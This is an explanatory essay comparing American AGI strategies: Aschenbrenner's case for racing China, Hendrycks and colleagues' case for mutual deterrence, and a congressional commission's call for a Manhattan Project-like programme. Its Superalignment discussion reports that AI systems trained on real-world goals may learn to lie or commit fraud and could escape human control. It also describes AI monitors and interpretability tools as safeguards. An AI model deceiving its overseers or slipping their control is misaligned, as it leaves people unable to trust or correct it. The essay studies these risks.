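# Deterrence versus racing to win in AGI national strategy

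## The shared fear and the question that divides the authors

Since 2024, several American writers have proposed national strategies for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Most of them believe that humans could lose control of such systems or their successors, and that the first country to build them could gain an overwhelming military advantage. They disagree about how the United States should respond. Some want it to race to win, speeding up its own AI development mainly to get there before China. Others expect that such a bid would provoke an attack, and want the great powers to deter one another from making it. *Situational Awareness* (2024), a book-length series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known case for racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr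 Wang, makes the best-known case for deterrence.

### Terms, and the arithmetic behind them

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI is a lower bar, though writers use the term loosely. Trent Kannegieter, a critic of Aschenbrenner's essays, describes Aschenbrenner's AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above human level (Kannegieter 2024, in *AI Timelines and National Security*). The congressional commission that called for a national AGI project in 2024 set the bar higher. According to MeriTalk, it defined AGI as systems that equal or exceed humans in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to superintelligence. So two people who both want to "win the race to AGI" may be aiming for different levels of capability.

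The distance between the two levels might be short, because AI research is itself a cognitive task. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term intelligence recursion for fully autonomous AI research, in which AIs design their successors. In their example, developers run 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, which together work as many hours as a million human researchers (10,000 × 100). They assume that all this labour speeds up progress only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. If the loop runs fast enough and doesn't level off, the result is what the mathematician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion in 1965.

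Aschenbrenner reaches the same tenfold figure by a different route in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*. He estimates that better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a factor of three. Over ten years, that adds up to five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000. He expects the equivalent of perhaps 100 million automated researchers, compared with a few hundred human researchers at a leading laboratory in 2024, and he thinks they could make that ten years of progress in a year or less.

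Both versions discount nearly all of the extra labour because computing power is limited. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and adding a million researchers adds no chips. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers would use the chips at least ten times better by avoiding bugs and running only the most useful experiments. This is an informed guess by someone who has done the work, with some agreement from colleagues at AI companies, but no measurements support it. His friend James Bradbury raised what Aschenbrenner considers perhaps the most compelling objection he has heard. Bradbury argues that academia already has tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers, yet they contribute surprisingly little to progress at the leading laboratories. They should contribute more if labour mattered as much as the arithmetic implies.

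The words "fully autonomous" also matter in the definition. If AI did 70 per cent of the research work instantly, the remaining 30 per cent would still take humans as long as before, so research could go at most about 3.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up requires machines to take over at least 90 per cent of the work, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the last tenth may be the hardest. His best guess is that this adds a couple of years.

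Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting position a strategic monopoly, which *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) describes as complete power to shape the world's fate.

### Who the authors are

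Aschenbrenner came to strategy from safety research. He had spent a year at OpenAI, working with its Superalignment team, before he published the essays in June 2024. OpenAI described the team's problem as how to "ensure AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent" and warned that failure could lead to human disempowerment or even extinction. In one line of work, Aschenbrenner and his colleagues had a small model supervise a larger, more capable one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine smarter than themselves. He reports that the larger model made up some of the gap left by its weak supervisor, "but certainly not all".

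Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that published a one-sentence statement in May 2023 ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Hendrycks was already comparing AI to nuclear weapons, saying that people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

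His two co-authors have influence in industry and politics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* introduced Schmidt as the former chief executive of Google and Wang as the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Wang held that post when the paper appeared. Aschenbrenner, from the opposing camp, cites with approval Schmidt's remark that people should unplug the computers once AI agents can talk to one another in a language humans cannot understand.

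Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to report each year on what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Party leaders in the Senate and House appoint its twelve members, three each. The subjects it lists range from World Trade Organization rules to foreign investment and cyber operations, but do not include AI safety (*About Us*). It belongs in the comparison because its November 2024 report urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, 2024). The commission is a useful check on the other authors because it shows that a body can evidently come to favor racing by thinking about China alone, with no background in AI safety.

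### What Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks agree on

Both camps think superintelligence may come soon. Aschenbrenner is more specific, calling AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and projecting superintelligence by the end of the decade. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence. Kannegieter objected in August 2024 that Aschenbrenner's dates rest on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A later date would help both camps, mostly by leaving more time for research on control, but it would do little to settle their disagreement over what a state should do when the technology is close.

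They also agree that superintelligence could be militarily decisive. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", probably enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. Hendrycks is more guarded, saying that a strategic monopoly probably requires a way around nuclear deterrence, which he calls "a high bar". But he thinks several ways around it are feasible, and that the prospect alone is enough to stop powerful states from accepting a large disadvantage.

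Aschenbrenner explains the technical basis for the fear of losing control in the chapter *Superalignment*. Alignment means making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend. When he wrote, the main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate what the system does and training strengthens the behavior they rate highly. The method works only while the raters can judge what they see, and they could not tell whether a million lines of code in a programming language the AI invented hid a security hole. A system trained by trial and error on a real-world goal, such as making money for a business, may well learn to lie or commit fraud because these sometimes work, and without competent raters nobody can train those habits out.

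The authors agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests about how likely that is to end in disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues treat loss of control as the default outcome of an intelligence recursion run at full speed. Aschenbrenner calls the problem solvable, says he is "not a doomer", and thinks misaligned superintelligence is "probably not the biggest AI risk". He worries more about new weapons of mass destruction, wars, and dictators who could use superintelligence to entrench their rule permanently. Someone who ranks the risks this way will naturally accept a greater risk of losing control in order to stay ahead of Beijing.

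Their views on haste are also similar. Aschenbrenner thinks that a transition from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in under a year would leave little time to find failures while they still do little harm, and that developers may need to stop for, say, six months partway through. Two countries in a close race would not stop. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point about states, arguing that a government that loses control of its AI "in a hurried bid for superiority" endangers every other country as well as its own.

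Neither camp believes that the answer is simply to hold back. Aschenbrenner has argued against a pause in AI development, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that voluntary industry pauses cannot change the competition between states. Others disagree. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, insists in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* (2025) that crossing the threshold "is not inevitable". A commenter on Hendrycks's post who broadly admired the paper complained that both works present as inevitable various things their authors also want. The complaint has some force, because if enough officials come to believe that a race or a regime of sabotage is unavoidable, they will probably act in ways that bring it about.

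### The nuclear history they borrow

Every proposal argues from the atomic age, and four episodes recur.

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, with British and Canadian help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The government paid, private companies did much of the building, and at its height the project employed more than 100,000 people. The first test came in July 1945, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan that August. People cite the project as proof that a government can force a technology into existence by spending without limit, but they less often mention that Soviet spies were inside it and that the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Aschenbrenner notes that the hydrogen bomb came seven years after Hiroshima and multiplied explosive yields a thousandfold, and he expects the step from AGI to superintelligence to matter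 in the same way.

In 1946, while only the United States had the bomb, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines upwards. Under the Baruch Plan, inspectors would look for cheating, and no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and rejected the plan. This is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes to negotiate from a lead, because the rival expected to catch up and preferred that to a fairly generous offer.

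Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening an unacceptable response. By the 1960s both superpowers were putting warheads in submarines and hardened silos, where a surprise attack could not destroy them all. Whoever struck first would therefore be destroyed in return, a condition strategists named mutual assured destruction (MAD). MAD requires no trust, but each side must be certain that enough of the other's weapons would survive a first strike. This is why Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which drones find submarines and factories build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, is so alarming if it is right.

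The same logic produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. A country whose missile defences could block retaliation could strike first and survive, so the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit those defences, at first to two sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors per site. This deliberately left most of their own populations exposed. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the idea of deliberate vulnerability to AI, where the exposed assets would be data centres.

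### The two disputed questions

Aschenbrenner and the commission both want the United States to reach superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner wants what he calls a healthy lead, about two years, so that the country can spend part of it on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose the attempt because they expect rivals to sabotage it before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner also writes that everyone will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before someone pulls irreversibly ahead. He and Hendrycks thus expect much the same temptation to sabotage but disagree about whether the United States could succeed despite it.

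The authors also disagree about when Washington should make a deal with Beijing. Aschenbrenner would wait until it is clear that the United States will win decisively, then offer China safety from interference and a share of the peaceful benefits if it accepts American-led rules. This plan depends on China having concluded that it has already lost. He calls an earlier treaty on safety "fanciful". Hendrycks and colleagues want the two countries to agree much sooner on which actions would draw which response and on what each side may see of the other's data centres. Their plan depends on China being able to damage an American project.

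## Leopold Aschenbrenner: win with a wide lead

Aschenbrenner's plan works only if Beijing concludes that it cannot catch up, so he has to show that a lead of a couple of years could make a nuclear power give up. A lead that short would not be enough in an ordinary arms race, but he thinks AI is different because it could speed up research. If automated researchers can do ten years of AI research in one, and their successors then do the same for weapons, a country two years ahead may have military technology twenty years ahead of its rival's.

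### The Gulf War comparison

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a twenty-year technological lead is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and it was dug in. Attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as dug-in defenders, but the American-led coalition barely matched Iraq's numbers. The ground war still lasted only 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and lost 31 tanks, compared with more than 3,000 for Iraq. Aschenbrenner credits a lead of 20 to 30 years in fairly ordinary technology such as guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

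Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of one to three years equals roughly 10 to 30 years at the old pace, so the arithmetic of his Gulf War comparison works. But the coalition had already built its better weapons and trained with them for years. A laboratory lead becomes a military one only once factories have produced the equipment, and he allows in *From AGI to Superintelligence* that robotics might cause a few years of delay. The 100-hour figure for the ground war also excludes the more than five weeks of bombing that came first.

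Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks a superintelligent military could get around them. He thinks it could find submarines and mobile launchers with better sensors, and send millions of mouse-sized drones behind enemy lines to sabotage the rest of the arsenal. For missile defence he points to Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. But if those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining one per cent would have meant three nuclear explosions. Every part of a disarming strike would have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. Aschenbrenner describes what such weapons might do, but he does not assess whether a president would trust them enough to attack.

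### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner thought China could outbuild the United States and steal its algorithms. He therefore disagreed with the many Americans who thought in 2024 that export controls on advanced chips had already settled the race.

He noted that Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation Nvidia had used for its A100. Huawei's equivalent gave perhaps two to three times less performance per dollar. He thought China could absorb the extra expense, because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. By his figures, manufacturing, memory and packaging account for less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the price of a data centre. Even a tenfold rise in manufacturing costs would therefore only about double the cost of a data centre. He conceded that nobody knew how many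 such chips China could make, and that China still depended on Western memory.

China had a clearer advantage in electricity. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of the decade to cost a trillion dollars and draw 100 gigawatts. Over the previous ten years, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total, while American capacity stayed almost flat.

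That left algorithms, where he expected American laboratories to be well ahead by default. He thought their advantage might soon be worth a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. He also thought Chinese companies could use stolen methods, though some people argue that a thief would need the unwritten know-how of the people who developed them. Aschenbrenner agreed that a huge training run takes such know-how, but said that Chinese companies already had it and that someone could explain the rest in an hour's phone call.

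Aschenbrenner most fears the theft of a finished model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI system. If China stole the weights of an automated AI researcher just as an intelligence explosion was starting, it could start its own explosion from the same point, even if it had been far behind, and it might go faster by taking fewer precautions. His argument doesn't depend on China already racing. In 2024 he thought its leaders probably had not yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he was planning for the day they did.

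### A dictatorship that could last

Aschenbrenner wants the United States in particular to win because he thinks superintelligence could remove almost every historical threat to a dictator's rule and make it permanent. Past dictators depended on people who could turn against them. He argues that a ruler with robot soldiers and police would have no mutiny or coup to fear, and that AI systems could watch every citizen for dissent, helped by nearly perfect lie detection.

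Aschenbrenner doesn't claim to know which values are right, so he wants a world where people can still notice and correct their mistakes, and permanent rule by one party would end that. He says his objection is more than a belief that American values are better. The argument doesn't depend on China planning to conquer anyone.

In *The Project*, the chapter on government control of AGI, Aschenbrenner says Americans can trust their government with such power because its institutions have lasted for centuries, and one of his examples is generals who refuse illegal orders. An army of perfectly obedient machines would remove that check in Washington as well as in Beijing. He sees part of this danger. He worries that the head of a private AI company could stage a coup, suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and hopes that allied governments would provide some restraint. But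 he doesn't explain what would replace generals who refuse illegal orders, and he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks would operate.

### What two years would buy

In *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner's best guess is that people will muddle through the problem of controlling superintelligence. Researchers would first use several imperfect methods to make slightly superhuman systems trustworthy. Experts can often judge work they could not have produced, and an AI assistant can point them to suspicious lines in a long program. Tools that inspect a model's internal workings might serve as lie detectors. Once these systems were trustworthy, people would use them to do the research needed to align much more capable successors.

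Nearly all the safety measures Aschenbrenner proposes take time or computing power, so a competitor who skipped them would move faster. He wants developers to have very strong evidence of safety before they start each new generation, to devote a large share of their chips to alignment research if necessary, and to keep powerful models on machines with no outside connection. They would also use other AI systems to monitor the ones doing the work. This monitoring might take as many chips as the work itself, which would halve the number of automated researchers a given set of chips could run.

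This is why he counts winning as a safety measure. A country with a two-year lead could delay for six months and still be a year and a half ahead, while a country with a two-month lead would have no room for delay. In *Lock Down the Labs* he adds that the leader could also use the time to have its AI systems work on defences after somebody invents a new weapon of mass destruction, or to let human officials catch up with events.

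On his account, however, winning takes a much shorter lead than safety does. He thinks a lead of months could be militarily decisive if AI improves fast enough. A country eight months ahead might therefore expect to win but have little time to spare for safety, and the prospect of winning would tempt it to press on. Aschenbrenner says that barely winning such a race would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". So his safety argument supports racing only if racing produces a wide lead, and it implies disaster if the lead is narrow.

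The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was and be willing to give up some of that lead. In the late 1950s American officials feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour when the United States was ahead. A president with similar doubts about Chinese AI would find it hard to approve a six-month delay. Aschenbrenner complained that no AI laboratory had shown much willingness to give up speed for safety. He was not confident that a government project would handle this well either, but he pointed out that one merged project could decide to slow down, whereas rival companies would have to agree to do so.

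### The case against an early treaty

The alternative is for the United States and China to agree to slow down together. Aschenbrenner's main objection is breakout, a secret or sudden dash by one party that defeats the agreement. He explains it in a footnote to *Situational Awareness* using nuclear arms control. The agreements of the 1980s led to large cuts but left each superpower with thousands of warheads. If each side has 3,000 and one secretly builds 300 more, it gains almost nothing, because the other can still destroy it. But if both have given up all their warheads, 300 secret ones could decide a war. He argues that deep disarmament is unstable because a little cheating gives such a large advantage, and that rapid technological change makes it more so. He also cites as evidence the arms limits after the First World War, including the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

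Aschenbrenner puts AI in the unstable category. If a few months' lead could be decisive, each government would be tempted to cheat and would fear the other was about to. He adds that climate treaties have achieved little on what he considers a far easier problem.

The argument is strong if cheating is easy to hide, but his own forecasts make that less obvious. A cluster that draws 100 gigawatts would be hard to hide. But he also expects companies to have many more chips running finished models for customers than training new ones, and to use those chips to run automated researchers when the time comes. A country could then break out of a treaty without building anything new. A treaty would have to check what ordinary commercial data centres were computing, which is much harder than counting buildings. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the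 dangers of superintelligence, still think an agreement is worth attempting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes one that would halt dangerous advances while leaving today's safe applications in use.

The temptation to cheat also depends on what a government expects to gain. A government that thought superintelligence would probably escape its control would have much less reason to attempt a breakout than one that expected to control it. Aschenbrenner, who calls alignment solvable, gives little weight to that possibility. He argues that any government worried enough to want a treaty would also understand that its international position was at stake. That is plausible, but it leaves open whether the government would be more afraid of losing control of superintelligence or of losing its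 international position.

### From locked laboratories to a government project

The first step in Aschenbrenner's plan is security. In June 2024 he thought the leading laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. *Lock Down the Labs* describes how little protection they had. Google DeepMind had published a security scale from level 0 to level 4 and placed itself at level 0. Defending against North Korea would require level 3, and defending against the most capable states would require level 4. According to a US indictment, a Google employee had stolen AI code by pasting it into a notes application and saving the notes as PDF files.

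His remedy resembles a nuclear weapons programme. Data centres would have no outside connection and would be as physically protected as a secure military base, and researchers would be intensively vetted and work in sealed facilities. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably still steal the weights from private companies if it made this its top priority, even after a crash effort to protect them. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the probability below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner responds to companies that complain about the friction by arguing that a country is better off doing research at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping the results than doing it at full speed and losing everything.

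Aschenbrenner's favourite precedent for secrecy comes from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish data showing that graphite could help sustain a nuclear chain reaction. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, had no published result to check it against, and chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this doomed the German bomb project.

Later writers mostly share his alarm, but some make the task look harder than he does. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a small AI model's design from its hardware's power consumption alone. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report based on a year's work on how to secure such an effort, states that China has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier laboratories, though no public record establishes penetration on that scale. AI Frontiers'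 *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting the weights alone would require security that nobody has yet achieved.

Protecting algorithms is a bigger problem for his plan, since he considers them the more urgent secret. He thinks they are defensible because only a few dozen people at each laboratory need to know the details of a breakthrough, and because trading firms keep secrets that someone could give away in an hour. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, were less hopeful when they extended their earlier work on protecting weights. A company can keep weights in one place, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, which makes them far harder to contain.

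In *The Project* Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. He imagined an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, in which the government would not need to own the laboratories. AI companies and cloud providers would join a national venture more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The core research team of a few hundred people would move to a secure site. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would join a coalition modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

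He presented all this mainly as a prediction. During the Covid pandemic, American leaders did almost nothing until the danger was obvious, and then within weeks Congress appropriated more than a tenth of the country's GDP. He expected AGI to produce a similar panic, and argued that if a government project was coming anyway, it should come early. He left open how to run it, a question that *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) partly addresses with four priorities and seven safety features for a project under direct American government control.

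### Whether the offer could come in time

Aschenbrenner would have the United States wait until it was clearly winning before offering China non-interference and shared benefits. One reason for the offer is to avoid a last-ditch Chinese attempt to sabotage the American project.

That attempt would have to come within the limited window that his footnote on disabling enemy clusters describes, before the leader has turned superintelligence into physical strength, such as impenetrable missile defences. The leader can still lose what it has built until then, but has little need for a deal afterwards.

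He leaves open how long that window would last. He thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down foreign militaries by hacking, before anyone builds a robot, in which case the window could be very short. If the advantage has to wait for factories, the window could last a few years. In his timetable, the intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, superintelligence arrives by 2030, and existing American weapons are probably obsolete by the early 2030s. China could then know for a year or more that it was losing while it was still able to destroy the data centres responsible.

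China would also have to believe the American promise. A country that dominates everyone else can break its word without much consequence, and Chinese leaders would know they were about to lose their bargaining power. They would have the most to gain from striking, or from demanding better terms, while the American lead was still vulnerable. That suggests the United States must make the offer earlier than Aschenbrenner proposes, when neither side can be sure of the outcome. But a deal made then would look a lot like the early agreement he dismisses.

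Secrecy complicates this further, because China can concede defeat only if it can see that it is losing, and closed laboratories hide the evidence. The United States could demonstrate what its systems do without revealing how they work. But a demonstration impressive enough to make China sign an agreement would also show China that it was running out of time.

As a partial answer, Aschenbrenner wants the government to protect data centres against sabotage and outright attack. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a May 2026 review of the essays' predictions, Dubach reports that Aschenbrenner also wants nuclear deterrence to cover strikes on data centres. A nuclear threat might well discourage a missile attack, but it seems much less believable against covert sabotage, because nobody may be sure who did it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect covert sabotage to come first.

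He also calls the nuclear bargain the only path that has been shown to work. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power. But the Soviet Union was one of the treaty's main authors and kept its own arsenal. The precedent therefore supports his separate proposal to share benefits with countries that agree not to build superintelligence, but it gives little support to the idea that a main rival will accept a subordinate place. The Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946 is evidence against that idea.

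### How wide the American lead is

The plan depends on a lead that the United States may not have. In 2024, Aschenbrenner himself cited Yi-Large, a Chinese model that had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on a public ranking more than a year after GPT-4 came out. In January 2026, the AI research group Epoch AI made a more systematic estimate by combining results from many tests into a single scale and measuring how long Chinese developers had taken to match each American high point. Since 2023, they had been seven months behind on average, with a range of four to fourteen months.

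The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave a similar figure of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. That figure is for the gap between the best models whose weights anyone can download and the best closed ones. The two estimates overlap because Chinese companies had by then released many of the strongest downloadable models, but the British figure does not compare China with the United States.

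Both estimates compare publicly available models. The real American lead is longer if American companies hold back their best systems for longer than Chinese companies do. It is also longer if Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests or train them on the output of American models, since the scores would then overstate what those developers could do alone. Neither estimate counts chips, which would determine how many automated researchers each country could run.

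Still, seven months is much less than two years. If the United States spent six of those months on safety, its lead would shrink to one month. An intelligence explosion might make a seven-month lead militarily decisive, since at ten times the normal pace those months would contain almost six years of ordinary progress. But if China could start its own explosion seven months later, the United States would still have less than seven months for safety work. By Aschenbrenner's standard, then, the measured lead is about large enough to make racing tempting, but too small for the United States to race safely.

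Aschenbrenner hoped that secrecy would widen the American lead, and he listed reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, among the methods that American laboratories needed to protect. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained this way to reason at length before answering. About four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published a description of how it had trained it. DeepSeek may have worked out most of the method itself, or it may have learned something from OpenAI's models, but either way secrecy did not give OpenAI a lead of anything like two years. A defender of Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that nobody had tried the security he recommended.

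### Critics in 2024, and Aschenbrenner since

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics in 2024 shared his fear of AI. Kannegieter questioned his dates. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a long critique posted on the Effective Altruism Forum that July, criticized his strategy. It draws on a 2023 study by Nathan Sears of ten threats to humanity as a whole, including nuclear weapons, climate change and the hole in the ozone layer. Sears found that great powers failed to deal with such threats when they came to see them as contests for national survival. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that Aschenbrenner encourages this view, and counts 31 uses of "national security" in his essays against six of "humanity". The count is weak evidence, since Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter to loss of control.

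The better objection is to his claim that he is only predicting. If officials believe that the nation's survival depends on AGI supremacy, they will race even without a serious competitor and be reluctant to slow down later. *Against Aschenbrenner* therefore calls the essays performative, meaning they help create the situation they describe. This matters for the healthy lead, because a government persuaded by the essays that it must win would also be expected to hold back for six months at the critical moment.

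The critic also accuses him of neglecting a pause and of being too pessimistic about cooperation, citing partial successes from Sears's list such as the ozone layer and biological weapons. Both are imperfect tests of the breakout argument. A country could not dominate the world by secretly making refrigerants that damage the ozone layer. Biological weapons are a closer comparison. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous programme, which supports Aschenbrenner's expectation of cheating, although the programme gave Moscow no decisive advantage.

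Aschenbrenner does not seem to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is in *The Project*, where he had already written that a government project is inevitable but may or may not turn out well. The project now looks less inevitable. Dubach found that by 21 May 2026 most of the essays' technological forecasts had come true or were on track, while most of the political ones had not. The laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no democratic coalition had formed, and export controls had loosened, contrary to what Aschenbrenner wanted. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may yet be right about the project. But if it will happen only if someone argues for it, his critics are entitled to treat his prediction as a recommendation.

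He also has a financial stake in AI. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (June 2024), he discussed leaving OpenAI and starting an AGI investment firm, and Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) cautioned readers that he was an investor in AI. His fund shares the essays' name, and press reports in the summer of 2025 put its assets above $1.5 billion. A treaty that halted AI development would presumably hurt such a fund, so he has a conflict of interest in dismissing treaties as well as in making his forecasts. That conflict doesn't explain everything he wrote, since investors would hardly welcome government control of the leading laboratories.

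Since 2024 he seems to have been much more active as an investor than as a strategist. He does not appear to have withdrawn the plan or revised the two-year figure in response to the later measurements. His investments suggest that he still expects the enormous build-up of computing power he predicted, but they do not indicate whether he still thinks China would accept a deal.

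## The congressional commission: a Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to start one. He had based his case on automated AI research and the time a wide lead would allow for safety. The commission argued more simply that AGI would bring great power and China might get it first, so the United States should hurry.

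### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) begins with the call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, which takes up fewer than 150 words. All 12 commissioners voted for the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which lists ten of its 32 recommendations as especially important. The AGI project is first among those ten, and the second recommendation would end a customs exemption for parcels worth less than $800.

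The commission defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass" the sharpest minds at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the two halves of this definition don't match. A machine as good as an ordinary person at everything would meet the first half but not the second. Congress would therefore be funding a project without knowing when it had succeeded.

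The first of the two tools the commission named was authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress normally provides money one year at a time, which makes it hard for a company to borrow against a government order. A multiyear contract would let the company start on a power plant or a chip order that takes years to pay off.

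The second tool was a "DX" rating under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill the government's DX orders before any others, including lower-rated military ones, so the Pentagon keeps the rating for a few programmes such as ballistic missile submarines. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted it for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could mean anything from chips to electrical transformers. A rating that broad would delay other weapons programmes without settling which AI company's order came first. It would also have no direct force in Taiwan, where one company makes nearly all advanced AI chips, as the commission noted in the same report.

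Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, told Axios in early 2025 that it would have to consist of contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the original Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry. The government owned the Manhattan Project's plants and bombs, but the commission did not say who would own an AGI.

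### What the commission left out

The recommendation has no budget, lead agency or deadline. It also doesn't address protecting the results from theft. Aschenbrenner considers that the first job, and the original Manhattan Project failed at it.

The most serious gap is loss of control. The commission asked for systems that outperform the best human minds at every task but did not ask for any research on keeping them under human direction. It did address safety elsewhere in its recommendations, urging Congress to help commercial space companies innovate quickly "while maintaining safety as a top priority" and devoting several recommendations to unsafe consumer goods from China. This suggests that the commissioners saw AGI as a prize and barely considered that it could be a hazard.

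The commission's sources may explain part of this. Its one hearing on emerging technologies that year covered quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries as well as AI. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, concentrated on Chinese investment and the institutions behind commercial development. That focus was reasonable for assessing China's AI industry, but it was a weak basis for deciding to build AGI.

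Axios asked Kuiken how the commission had weighed the danger that humans could lose control. He answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", and added that there were risks along the way that people would have to confront. His preference for American democracy doesn't address loss of control, because it matters which government has AGI only if that government can control it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a hurried project is the most likely way to end up with AGI that nobody controls. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, said in the same interview that light regulation didn't concern him at that point, and that he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead.

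### The commissioners' reasons

Kuiken gave his main reason at a hearing on the report. The Washington Times quoted him as saying that "being the first mover on artificial general intelligence is critical" and that if China got there first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage". He didn't explain why the disadvantage would be perpetual. Aschenbrenner's answer is that AGI would automate research and turn a small lead into a huge one. Without a mechanism like that, a second mover could catch up, as the Soviet Union did four years after the first American bomb.

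Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, argued from history, telling Reuters that countries that are "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often shift the global balance of power. But a country can exploit a technology without having invented it. German engineers built the first practical cars, and the United States gained far more from them because it learned to make them by the million. Helberg may well be right about the history, but it supports spreading AI through the economy at least as much as it supports racing to build one extremely capable system.

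Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, so he had a commercial interest in more government spending on AI. According to ThePrint, he said energy was holding back the training of large models and suggested faster permits for data centres as one way government and industry could work together. OpenAI was asking for more public money for AI at about the same time.

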